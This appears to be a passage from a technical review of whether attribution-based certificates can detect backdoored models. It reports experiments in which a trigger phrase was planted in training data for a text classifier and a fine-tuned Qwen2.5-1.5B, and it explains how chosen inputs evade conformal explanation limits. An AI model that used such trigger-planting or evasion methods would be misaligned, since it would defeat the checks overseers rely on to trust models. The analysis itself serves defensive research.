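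The experiments support the warning about predictions better than they support the proposed remedy. In one, an attacker planted a cue in the training messages of a linear text classifier. The attack's success rate rose from 28 to 88 per cent, while accuracy on validation data improved from 73 to 89 per cent. The drift in the model's average attribution rose from 0.10 to 0.18, which is a warning sign, but it stayed below the certificate's limit of 0.20, so the explanation would still have passed.

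The test on a language model was less encouraging. Shakhovska and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely, and planted a trigger phrase in some of the training messages. With the phrase in 20 per cent of one class, the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time. Testing predictions on clean messages did not detect the attack, as the theorem implies. IG on the same messages did not detect it either, because the trigger phrase never appeared in them. Shakhovska and colleagues report this as a boundary case. Even without an attack, the drift of the IG profile was at least 0.20 for every amount of training data they tried, so the model would have failed the explanation test anyway.

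### Typical inputs and chosen inputs

The conformal limit of Shakhovska and colleagues, from the previous section, comes closer to a bound on attribution changes. Each calibration case gives one value for how fast its explanation changes. Suppose there are 99 such values. If a new case arises in the same way as the others, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the probability that it stays within the 90th smallest of the 99 values is at least 90 per cent. Shakhovska and colleagues say they computed such a limit for a deep network, but they give no value for it, and the figure they cite shows a different experiment.

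An attacker breaks the assumption by choosing an input because its value is high. Even if only 10 per cent of inputs exceed the limit, they can be very close to almost all the others. Suppose that small colour images vary around an average image with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of their 3,072 values, and that the explanation is unstable only beyond a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the average. A random image has a 10 per cent chance of lying beyond that boundary, so a limit that holds for 90 per cent of images can leave out the whole unstable region.

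An attacker who may change an image by 0.3 in $\ell_2$ norm can move it three standard deviations toward the boundary, which is enough to push 96 per cent of images into the unstable region. Spread evenly over the image, this change is about 1.4 grey levels per value. A limit that holds for nine out of ten random images can therefore fail for nearly all attacked images.

Calibrating on attacked images would help as long as future attackers used the same method. An attacker with a better search would again choose inputs that the calibration images do not represent.
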